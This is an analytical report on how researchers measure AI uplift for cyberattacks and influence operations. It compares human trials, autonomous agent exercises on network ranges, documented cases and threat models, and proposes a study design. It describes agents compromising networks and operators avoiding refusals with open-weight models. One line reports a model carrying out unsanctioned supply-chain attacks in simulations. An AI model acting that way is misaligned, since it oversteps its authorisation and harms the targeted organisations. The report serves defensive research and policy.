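Checking results takes time too. The $18 version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, of which six (55%) were valid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. If each finding takes an hour to check, someone has to spend 11 hours to identify the six valid ones. An attacker can skip the checking and try everything the agent reports, but that wastes time and may alert the defenders.

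Agents can also do things nobody asked for, which gives a careful actor another reason to pay someone to watch them. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Waiting is part of a long operation but involves little labor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a patient actor can wait for favorable conditions and learn from failed attempts. It cites the security company Mandiant's finding that intruders in 2025 had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before being detected. A 15-hour agent run would fill less than 5% of that time. Working faster doesn't shorten a wait that depends on the target, such as a spy's wait for a ministry to send a particular email.

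In network monitoring, AI may replace more people than the hours worked suggest. Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even if they have almost nothing to do. One agent could keep watch and call a person only when something changed, much as the Russian-linked espionage group's agents watched for detected malware. A small group that could never have staffed a night shift would gain a lot from this, even though the gain would barely show in a count of hours worked.

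### Claims about whole teams

Accounts of AI-enabled attacks often say that AI did the work of a team, but their numbers are usually hard to trace. The technology news site VentureBeat writes that campaigns like the 2025 Chinese state-sponsored one traditionally required "10-15 skilled operators" and months of preparation. The article attributes the figure to Anthropic's report but doesn't explain which earlier campaigns it describes or how the operators were counted.

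This figure and Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work don't establish that one to three people replaced a team of 10 to 15. Anthropic never said how many people ran the campaign. Both numbers are also judgments, and one counts people while the other is a share of activity, so a headcount calculated from them would be a guess.

VentureBeat also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said Claude did the work of "nearly an entire red team", a group of professionals who test defenses by attacking them. This claim at least has a clear source, and Klein had seen the activity. But red teams vary in size, so we can't derive a number of jobs replaced from it.

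The article adds that campaigns of three to six months shrank to between 24 and 48 hours, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that some sessions continued over several days. The claim also lacks a comparable measurement of people working at their own pace, a problem that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) found in claims about AI's speed in both attack and defence. VentureBeat's most useful detail may be that people intervened at only four to six decision points per campaign. This doesn't show how many staff the group needed, because someone with the right knowledge still had to be available for each decision.

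### Propaganda before and after AI

Influence operations offer better evidence because researchers can compare the same propagandist before and after it adopted AI. Writing is also a large part of the work, and much of that writing is public.

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) estimated how much money AI could save propagandists, before there was much evidence from real campaigns. It compared the cost of paying people to write posts with the cost of paying them to check posts drafted by AI. It estimated that AI would start to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, and that a highly reliable language model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%.

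A simplified calculation shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose checking a draft takes a quarter as long as writing a post, and the AI costs almost nothing. If only one draft in four is usable, checking four drafts takes as long as writing one post, so the propagandist breaks even. If every draft is usable, the propagandist saves 75% of the labor. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the usable share is now probably close to 100% for short posts. Most of the remaining labor is checking, which a careless propagandist can skip.

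Musser's model covers only the cost of producing content. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. When people read articles from both periods, the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

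This is stronger evidence than a claim about a hypothetical team, because the earlier output is on record. But it has no control group. The site might have received more money or hired more people around the same time, and either could explain part of the increase.

The study also doesn't show that the site changed more minds. The total effect of a propaganda site depends on three quantities:

total effect = articles × readers per article × effect per reader

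Wack and colleagues found that the number of articles rose while each article's effect on a reader stayed about the same. If the site's total audience didn't change, doubling the number of articles would halve the number of readers per article, and the total effect would stay the same. More articles on more subjects might attract new readers, but an experiment that gives people an article to read can't measure that.

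AI did not replace local staff in a more recent case. In October 2026, The Record reported on two campaigns that OpenAI had found on ChatGPT. Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks, but they also set up a sham research center in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These staff were presumably valuable because they were real people with ordinary lives in the region. An estimate of hours saved would leave out that value, because AI-written text can't make an office in another country look genuine.

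Some of the Russian claims spread so widely that officials denied them, which shows that the claims reached an audience but not that anyone believed them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, while the comments they wrote with AI for social media attracted little notice. Comments needed the least labor of any part of the campaign, so AI could reduce that labor to almost nothing, but they also had the least visible effect.

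### What freelance work can show

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring jobs replaced than a time horizon does. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), giving agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

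An agent that gets 41% of freelance projects right would save less than 41% of freelancers' hours. A client can't know in advance which projects the agent will get right, so someone has to check them all. If checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, and a freelancer redoes every failure from scratch, human work falls by about 31%.

The index is relevant to the parts of a hostile operation that resemble ordinary business. Propagandists need graphics and videos, and criminals who sell stolen data need websites and customer records. The index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that a small group no longer needs much of the help it would once have hired for this work.

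The index is much less informative about break-ins, because a freelance client wants the project to succeed and supplies the necessary files, while a network's owner tries to make the attacker fail. The scores don't track hacking ability well either. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores only about 21% on the index, yet it broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed.

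## Why the methods give different answers

GPT-6 Astra's modest score on freelance projects and its perfect record on Zero Energy come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But researchers have also gotten opposite results from the same tasks. On May 28, 2026, RAND published the trial in which almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, reported that AI agents had solved every challenge in the trial.

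### RAND's retest

The team gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the AI cost less than $20 for the whole set. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only occasionally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

The challenges were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But at least four other things changed at once:

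- The trial's participants had the leading models of August 2025, while the agents ran on models from 2026. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the eight months to April 2026 would make the tasks a model can complete about three times as long.
- The participants had chatbots, while Claude Code is an agent.
- Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals. In the retest, refusals didn't keep the agents from finishing any challenge.
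- The participants were novices and technical people who had never seen the challenges. In the retest, the researchers ran the agents themselves.

If each of these factors has two settings, there are 16 possible combinations, and RAND has results for only two of them. Those two results show how much all four changes achieved together, but not how much each contributed.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents on ten challenges modeled on serious flaws in real company networks. RAND's participants had the last two models as chatbots. SC Media reports that the agents solved nine of the ten challenges. This suggests that 2025 models were already much more capable as agents than RAND's trial implied, and that the change from chatbot to agent explains a good part of the gap. The evidence is only suggestive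 because the challenges were different from RAND's and security researchers were in charge.

The size of that change also depends on the software around the model. Wiz, a cloud security company, finds that some models do substantially better or worse when the agent framework changes. Gemini 4 Argon's score barely changes in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* ranking, at 77.2% with one framework and 77.0% with another.

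Refusals may hinder attackers less in future than they did in the trial. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that downloadable models have little resistance to misuse, so an attacker who can accept a somewhat weaker model can largely avoid refusals.

The operator's skill is the hardest factor to assess. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that complex attacks are now accessible to "anyone who can install Claude Code". This is a plausible inference, since the prompts required no expertise and a chatbot can help with the installation, but no novices took part in the retest. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognize when a process had hung. A novice might wait for hours on a hung process or conclude that the task was impossible.

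The challenges also made it easy to tell when the agent had succeeded, because it had to produce a hidden string. Real networks have no such check, so a novice would have to decide whether to believe the agent's report.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closest to testing novices with agents. It followed one newcomer to hacking competitions, who used an agent framework, over an extended period and compared the results with those of competitors in national challenges who had no agents. The researchers concluded that AI could let a beginner work at a strategic level early on. However, this beginner was a skilled IT professional, and one person's results can't show how novices in general would perform.

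The retest's figures for time and cost are slightly less reliable because at least one agent had a head start. Sperisen and colleagues saw it use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. This is a realistic danger for companies that clean up only part of an intrusion.

### How low uplift and high autonomy can both be true

In the trial, the model could affect the target only through a person who had to understand and carry out its advice, whereas in the retest it acted on the target directly. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter, even when the model is the same. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice without AI succeeds at each step half the time. A chatbot gives correct advice for 90% of steps, but the novice manages to carry out correct advice only 60% of the time. An agent can carry out the steps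 itself.

| | Success at each step | Success at all five |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 50% | 3% |
| Novice with chatbot | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 5% |
| Agent alone | 90% | 59% |

A trial would need roughly 2,700 people per group to detect the chatbot's uplift of about 1.5 percentage points. An exercise with the agent would give a success rate of 59%, and both results would be correct.

If 70% of novices could install the agent and set the task properly, about 41% would complete the attack. The uplift would then be 38 points, and a trial would need only about 18 people per group. If participants in RAND's original trial had been using agents, the trial would probably have been large enough to detect an effect that big.

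Human involvement can also help. In one of the tests that SC Media describes, an agent worked for an hour and used its tools about 500 times without finding a weakness that a human analyst found in about five minutes. Agents tended to repeat a failing method, while people were better at switching to a different one. Wiz Research and Irregular also saw the agents do worse with less direction.

The same mechanism helps explain why novices in the biology trials gained more on computer tasks than in laboratory work. Uplift also varies between models, so an uplift figure applies to a particular model as well as a particular task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human studies of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a trial with an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude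 Sonnet 4. Anthropic released both models on the same day.

The word "uplift" adds to the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label, partly because research communities use it for different questions. In AI safety it usually refers to added capability that could create or increase a risk, while in studies of work it can mean any measurable improvement. A reader who sees "no significant uplift" may conclude that the model isn't dangerous, even though the trial measured only what certain people did with it in eight hours.

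One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well users can exploit an AI system now with how well they could after several years of practice. RAND's trial measured only what users could do at the time.

### Undefended ranges and attackers who retreat

Agents can take over whole networks on ranges, but the less skilled attacker Amazon described gave up on well-protected networks and looked for easier ones. Timing partly explains the difference, because that attacker was active in January and February 2026, before any model had completed The Last Ones.

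Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion from its April results that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This is consistent with what Amazon saw.

The conflict is sharper with Zero Energy. It had stronger protection, yet the two Astra models compromised it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though Thesis9 notes that more time or different prompts might have helped. An attacker with the models of early 2026 would probably have had to retreat from such a network too.

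Active defense accounts for more of the difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same ranges with and without AI defenders. Attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without a defender and 0% to 55% of the time with one. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. On a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines from 11 to about six and slowed the attacker to a third of its unopposed speed.

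These results depend heavily on the defender. A smaller model detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the larger one did, but it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker still captured 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The experiments also combine two kinds of protection, because the defenders both strengthened the machines and responded to the attack. Either can stop an attacker, but in different ways. On one set of ranges, the sessions lasted only 60 minutes, so a defender who merely delayed the attacker could appear to have stopped the attack completely.

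Real attackers can also abandon a hard target for easier ones. Suppose each attempt takes two hours on an easy target and 40 on a hard one, and the attacker succeeds half the time on either. In 40 hours, the attacker can expect ten successes against easy targets or half a success against a hard one. It makes sense to abandon the hard target unless it is worth more than 20 times as much as an easy one, even if the attacker is capable of breaking into it.

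Amazon's attacker also seems to have lacked ability, but in general, a retreat shows only that an attacker preferred another target. An agent on a range has no other target to choose, so ranges are more relevant to spies seeking a particular ministry's secrets than to criminals who will steal money from anyone.

### Skill in platform data and in competitions

Guru and colleagues found that skill was only weakly related to the rest of a banned user's risk score, while Hack The Box's competition data suggest that AI speeds up elite teams and can slow weaker ones. These studies measure different outcomes. A competition gives every team the same puzzles, so differences in technical ability directly affect the results. A criminal, however, can choose an easy victim, and a risk score also includes intent and possible harm. Skill could therefore matter much more for solving a given problem than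 for how dangerous someone is.

Errors in grading people's skill probably widen the gap. A standard formula shows how much difference they could make:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of skill measure × reliability of outcome measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences instead of error. Nobody has published the reliabilities of the skill measure and the rest of the score in Anthropic's data. If both were 0.5, for example, the observed correlation of 0.28 would imply a true correlation of 0.56, and skill would account for about 31% of the variation in the rest of the score, not 8%.

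The competition data probably err in the other direction, because Hack The Box judged teams' skill by their results in the same competition.

Comparing the best teams also favors the larger group, which has more chances to include an exceptional team. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI were faster in Hack The Box's benchmarks but that the top human team solved more challenges. In the November 2025 competition, 958 teams competed without AI and 120 with it, so the best team would come from the human group about 89% of the time even if AI made no difference.

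To resolve this conflict, researchers would need to test people's skill beforehand, give them all the same agent, and have them attack both assigned targets and targets they choose themselves. If freedom to choose targets explains the weak relationship between skill and success in Anthropic's data, skill should predict success much better on the assigned targets than on the chosen ones.

### Lone operators and missing long campaigns

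Investigators have found several individuals who used agents to attack many organizations, but no clear case of a low-skilled individual who kept access to a defended network for months. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a hacker who breached 14 companies while agents did most of the work. The hacker also made serious mistakes, which are better evidence of inexperience than vague prompts, because experts can write vague prompts too. This case is one of the closest matches so far to Anthropic's claim about unsophisticated attackers, but there is no sign that the hacker stayed in any company's network for long.

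Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of expert staff has helped keep states from using cyber operations for broad, sustained effects, and that AI agents will ease that shortage. If agents are removing this constraint, it may seem strange that long campaigns by newcomers haven't also appeared.

Delay is one explanation. The earliest date on which the public could learn of an operation is:

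start date + length of operation + time to discover it + time to publish

Suppose that agents became good enough in April 2026. A three-week series of break-ins that investigators noticed at once and took two months to write up could be public by late June. A nine-month intrusion that took another month to discover and two to write up would not be public before April 2027, so the absence of such cases from the record in December 2026 is not evidence that none took place. A three-month intrusion with the same delays could have become public in October, so the absence of those cases is already weak evidence.

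Carelessness could also produce this pattern. If an operator's mistakes give them a 20% chance of exposure each week, they have an 80% chance of completing a one-week series of attacks but only about a 5% chance of lasting 13 weeks. Agents that handle the technical steps well wouldn't help much if the operator keeps making other mistakes that could expose the operation.

The agents themselves may fail over long periods. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarizes the failures that the International AI Safety Report described in February 2026. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and couldn't recover from simple errors without help. The Zero Energy results supersede these findings for attacks that last a day or two, but they don't show how often such errors occur over several months.

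Most people who want to run long campaigns may already have staff. Spies need to remain in a network, and they usually work for states. A lone criminal can often make more money by moving to a new victim than by staying with the last one. Long campaigns by newcomers might therefore remain rare even if AI agents made them possible.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If delay is the reason, long cases should start to appear in 2027. If carelessness is the reason, investigators should keep finding newcomers whose operations end early because of their own mistakes. If motive is the reason, newcomers who lose access usually won't try to regain it.

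### The methods side by side

The last column of the table gives the likely error from using each method to judge how far AI has widened the set of people who can run sustained operations.

| Method | Question answered | Unit | Comparison | Delay from data to publication | Main blind spot | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with people | Does access to AI change what a person achieves? | Difference or ratio in results | Similar people without AI | About 4 to 9 months for RAND's trial | Real attackers, long operations and newer agents | Too low for current agents |
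| Exercises with AI agents | How far does an agent get when a person only starts it? | Steps or completed runs | Other models, sometimes professionals | About 3 weeks for Zero Energy; 2 months for RAND's retest | Defenders who respond | Too high for defended networks; too low for agents with skilled direction |
| Documented cases | Has this happened at least once? | One operation | Usually an expert's view of what it once required | Weeks to many months | Careful, quiet attackers and failed attempts | Too high for typical attackers; too low for patient ones |
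| Platform and incident data | How common is it, and is it changing? | Accounts, breaches or exploited flaws | Earlier periods | About 2 to 15 months for Anthropic's 832 accounts | Activity elsewhere, and orchestration | Could be either; probably understates skill |
| Estimates of labor replaced | How much human work would this have taken? | Hours, staff or dollars | Measured or estimated human effort | At least that of the underlying exercise or case | Supervision, and work nobody would have paid for | Too high for staff saved; too low for new abilities |

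Because the delay between testing and publication varies, two reports from the same month can describe very different technology. Constantin notes that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published the results less than three weeks later. RAND's trial, published in May, covered models from the previous summer.

Averaging the results wouldn't solve the problem, because an uplift in percentage points and a count of completed runs are different quantities. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several complementary studies whose results agree. That is sensible when the studies address the same question, but studies of different questions may agree by coincidence or differ without contradicting each other.

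### A study that could separate the explanations

A more decisive study would compare novices, skilled individuals and small teams, each with no AI, a chatbot or an agent, for nine groups in total. The chatbot and the agent should run on the same model version with the same safeguards, so that neither a newer model nor fewer refusals could explain a difference between them. A tenth group of agents working without people would show what the people contributed.

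Participants would have four weeks to break into a copy of a company network, find particular documents and keep their access for as long as possible. Live defenders would try to detect and remove them. To limit the cost, each network could have an AI defender like those Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, with a small human team handling the serious alerts. The defending model would have to stay the same throughout.

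The researchers would record how many hours each person worked, how long they kept access, and how often they got back in after an eviction. They would also log every human intervention and classify it as fixing a technical problem, checking a result, choosing the next step, or restraining the agent. Before the study, they would test each participant's technical skill and ability to lead a team. Paskov and colleagues suggest accounting for prior experience during random assignment to keep the groups similar.

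A further experiment could test for the bottleneck directly. After two weeks, the researchers could randomly offer participants extra working hours, advice from a security specialist, or advice from an experienced manager. Whichever kind of help improved results most would show what that type of attacker lacked.

The hypotheses predict different patterns:

| Hypothesis | Results across the groups | Record of interventions and help |
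|---|---|---|
| Expertise is the bottleneck | With agents, novices come close to skilled individuals | Novices without agents gain most from a specialist |
| Labor is the bottleneck | Skilled individuals with agents match teams without AI; novices stay behind | Extra hours help most; human hours per success fall sharply with agents |
| Orchestration is the bottleneck | People with equal technical skill and the same agent get very different results | Choosing the next step matters most; a manager helps more than a specialist |
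| Agents coordinate as well as people | All groups with agents do about as well as agents alone | Interventions and extra help make little difference |
| Staying hidden is the bottleneck | Agents increase break-ins but hardly increase weeks of access | Most operations end soon after detection, whatever help people get |

The answer could change during the study. Novices with agents might match skilled people in the first week, then fall behind once defenders start removing them. That pattern would fit both RAND's retest and the absence of long campaigns by beginners.

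The first practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. Detecting the rise from 20% to 38% in the earlier example would again take 98 individuals or teams per group. With four people per team, the nine groups would require 1,764 participants. At 80 hours each and $60 an hour, wages alone would cost about $8.5 million. If the effect were as large as the one Yu and colleagues found for reaching the internal network, 14 individuals or teams per group would be enough, for a total of 252 participants and about $1.2 million in wages.

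Distinguishing between the hypotheses is harder than detecting an effect. To show that novices gain more than skilled people, researchers have to compare two gains, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting a difference between two gains takes about twice as many people in each group as detecting a single gain of the same size, and it takes four groups instead of two.

Keeping participants in the group without AI from using it for four weeks would also be difficult. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. AI companies would have to keep the same model version available for the whole study, although real attackers would switch to a better one as soon as it came out.

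The participants wouldn't behave exactly like criminals either, because they wouldn't risk prison. The researchers could reduce a participant's pay whenever the defenders identified them, but losing pay is a weak substitute for the fear of arrest.

The ethical problems are more serious. The study would teach some novices to attack networks, and it might require agents without their usual safeguards. The researchers could screen participants and prevent them from keeping any tools, but couldn't make them forget what they had learned. Agents have reached real systems during security tests, so the network would need strict isolation. Cutting off the internet would make the study safer but less realistic. Detailed logs could help attackers avoid the mistakes that stopped others, so only vetted researchers should see them in full.

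Natural experiments could provide some of the evidence more safely. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to use the staggered release of new products. OpenAI, for example, limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security professionals, according to Thesis9. If it admitted some applicants later than others only because capacity was limited, researchers could compare the two groups' work while the second group waited. This would show how much agents help skilled people, but not what they do for novices.

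A smaller first trial could leave out the teams and the groups without AI. It would test novices and skilled individuals, each using either a chatbot or an agent. With 40 people in each of the four groups, it would be about the size of RAND's original trial. That should be enough to show whether novices do much better with an agent than with a chatbot. But it could reliably detect a difference between the novices' and skilled participants' gains only if that difference was around 44 percentage points or more.

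## What the choice of method does to threat models

Companies, governments and AI developers have to decide how to protect themselves long before anyone could finish such a trial. Many of them rely on a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what means, against what, and how often. A quantitative threat model turns that description into expected harm:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

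If 100 actors each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. Doubling any one of these four numbers doubles the total.

The methods inform different terms in a threat model. Trials and exercises are mostly evidence about the chance of success, estimates of labor replaced about attempts per actor, and platform data about the number of actors. A documented case shows only that some number is above zero. An analyst who relies on a single method will tend to update one term and leave the others at their pre-AI values.

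### SaferAI's nine models

In December 2025, the AI risk organization SaferAI made one of the first attempts to estimate all four terms. Murray and colleagues built nine models, each combining an attacker at one of RAND's levels with a type of target and a type of attack. They range from a hobbyist's phishing emails (OC1) to a leading state's top-priority espionage (OC5), with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between.

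The team first estimated a baseline, the risk when AI gives attackers negligible help. They used reports from government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years, and an expert reviewed each model. They calculated an attack's overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage essential to that type of attack.

To connect AI's abilities to the four terms, they then chose two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve every task up to a given one. The experts were to estimate how many actors would then attempt this kind of attack, how often, and with what success and damage.

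Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, answered these questions for ransomware attacks on small businesses. In this Delphi study, they gave estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. The scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the team used AI for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

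In the last step, a computer simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for each term from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible annual losses.

The team ran the simulation for two levels of AI. "State of the art" meant the best scores of October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench). "Saturated" meant AI that could solve even the hardest task on each benchmark.

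Models have improved a lot since then. On a different set of capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those tasks in training, so it built a newer set, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on it. These scores don't convert into percentages on Cybench or BountyBench, but they suggest that the "saturated" setting is now closer to reality than the "state of the art" one.

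### What the models found

At the state-of-the-art level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in hobbyist phishing. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because the target and the type of attack usually change along with the attacker. For example, hobbyists appear only in the phishing scenario and OC5 states only in the espionage one.

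Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and OC5 espionage. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also noticed a statistical problem. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers an average even if the most likely value doesn't fall. For quantities such as the number of actors, the models calculate the average as:

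average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of actors runs from 10 to 150, with 20 most likely. The average is 40. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 35, the average falls to 23. The model then shows 42% fewer actors even though the expert expected more. The fall in the espionage scenario, the closest of the nine to a sustained operation, may therefore come mostly from narrower ranges rather than an expected drop in the number of spies.

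The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors and the damage, than about chances of success. One reason is that a 50% chance can at most double, while the number of attackers could grow a hundredfold. Another is probably a lack of evidence, because researchers can test whether an attack works but nobody has a full count of attackers. Small disagreements about success still matter over a long attack. If an attack has eight stages, an 80% chance of success at each stage gives a 17% chance overall, and an 85% chance gives 27%.

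The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the same bias affects the eight scenarios that only simulated experts assessed, the threat models for those scenarios understate AI's effect.

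No single term explained most of the change across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. The hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 shopping sites is one counterexample, which suggests that this term should be re-examined.

### Busier attackers or more of them

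Murray and colleagues call the growth in the number of attacks "volume uplift":

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

Suppose that 100 actors make four attempts each without AI. Suppose also that these original actors succeed 10% of the time and newcomers 2% of the time. The table compares two futures with the same volume uplift.

| | Without AI | Busier attackers | Wave of newcomers |
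|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 450 |
| Attempts per actor | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Total attempts | 400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Volume uplift | – | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Successful attacks | 40 | 132 | 68 |

SaferAI uses logarithms to calculate how much each factor contributes to an increase. By that method, extra attempts per actor account for 73% of the growth in the first future (ln 3 ÷ ln 4.5) and none of it in the second.

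The two futures call for different defenses. Arresting ten people prevents 120 attempts a year if attackers are busier, but only 40 if there are more of them. Police can also follow 100 established groups more easily than hundreds of people with no record. If there are many newcomers, it makes more sense to limit who can get a capable agent and to give every organization cheap basic protection, since most of the new attackers aren't very skilled.

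The harm also differs. Busier attackers more than triple the number of successful attacks, while the newcomers raise it by 70%. The newcomers pull down the average chance of success in both futures, to 7.3% in one and 3.8% in the other. An analyst who only counted attempts couldn't tell the futures apart, so choosing a defense depends on data about individual actors.

### Ranking attackers

A threat model that uses RAND's levels has to assign each actor to one. The results of RAND's trial give little reason to move novices to a higher level. The results on Zero Energy, where agents needed only an objective, suggest ranking actors partly by which agent they can get. Anthropic's data on banned accounts support ranking actors by what they do with AI, whatever their skill.

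Mixing these approaches can lead an analyst to count the same improvement twice. If a hobbyist with agents now performs like a criminal group at OC3, the analyst can record either a hobbyist with a higher chance of success or one more OC3 actor, but not both.

The approach also works poorly for a completely new kind of attacker. Murray and colleagues give the example of "script kiddies" attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If none do so today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate the new number directly, without past cases. Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers is largely about people like this, so SaferAI's models are least able to address that part of the dispute.

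The team did look for a milder version, which they call target uplift, by modeling attacks on small and large targets separately. They found no clear sign that AI moves ransomware groups from small companies to large ones. For infrastructure, the number of actors attacking large facilities grew more than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grew less. The models have no separate term for orchestration. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI that can plan an attack could increase both the number of capable actors and their attempts, but they leave this for future work.

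### Working out who is responsible

Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. How much value it has lost depends on how often other attackers can produce sophisticated work. Suppose that states carry out 5% of intrusions and that 80% of theirs look sophisticated. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a sophisticated-looking intrusion came from a state:

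chance of a state = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × s)

Here s is the share of everyone else's intrusions that look sophisticated.

| Share of other intrusions that look sophisticated | Chance that a sophisticated intrusion came from a state |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 30% | 12% |

A rise from 2% to 5% is enough to change an investigator's conclusion from "probably a state" to "probably not a state". An investigator who trusts RAND's trial would stay near the first row, while one who trusts the exercises with agents would move toward the last. Anthropic's hand-picked cases can't show which of them is right. Either mistake could be serious, since a government might retaliate against a state that had no part in the crime, or treat espionage as ordinary theft.

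Investigators have other clues. Anthropic linked its espionage case to Russia through an operator's language, the group's methods and targets, and public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. AI may weaken some of these clues too. Agents that constantly rebuild malware leave less stable code to compare between attacks, and free agent frameworks give unrelated attackers the same tools. Targets are harder to disguise, because a spy who needs drone designs has to break into organizations that have them.

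The way an attacker handles failure can also show how skilled they are. It revealed the limited skill of Amazon's attacker, whose software alone looked like the work of a well-funded team. This clue will become less useful too if agents get good at recovering from failure by themselves.

### What defenders would do first

A security team that relied only on RAND's trial would have little reason to change its plans. A team that relied only on the exercises would spend its money on detecting and removing intruders, because AISI's agents succeeded on networks where nobody responded. The documented cases make basic protection look more urgent, because the attacks were broad and several attackers abandoned difficult targets.

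Estimates of labor replaced suggest that defenders should prepare for more attacks. A company that investigates four serious alerts a week, at two hours each, spends eight hours on them. A volume uplift of 4.5 would raise that to 36 hours, nearly a full-time job, even if no attack is any better than before. Such a company may need automated sorting of alerts more than stronger defenses against intrusion.

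In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that defenders have a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give them an advantage. Its length is roughly the delay before similar abilities appear in downloadable models, which AISI estimated in July at four to seven months. In Verizon's data, the median time to fix a flaw already under attack was 43 days, so the window is long enough for a typical repair. But organizations completely fixed only about a quarter of those flaws, so for many organizations the limit is whether they make the repair at all.

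### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Many AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cyber thresholds in these frameworks as of January 2026. The last column below is an inference from their wording.

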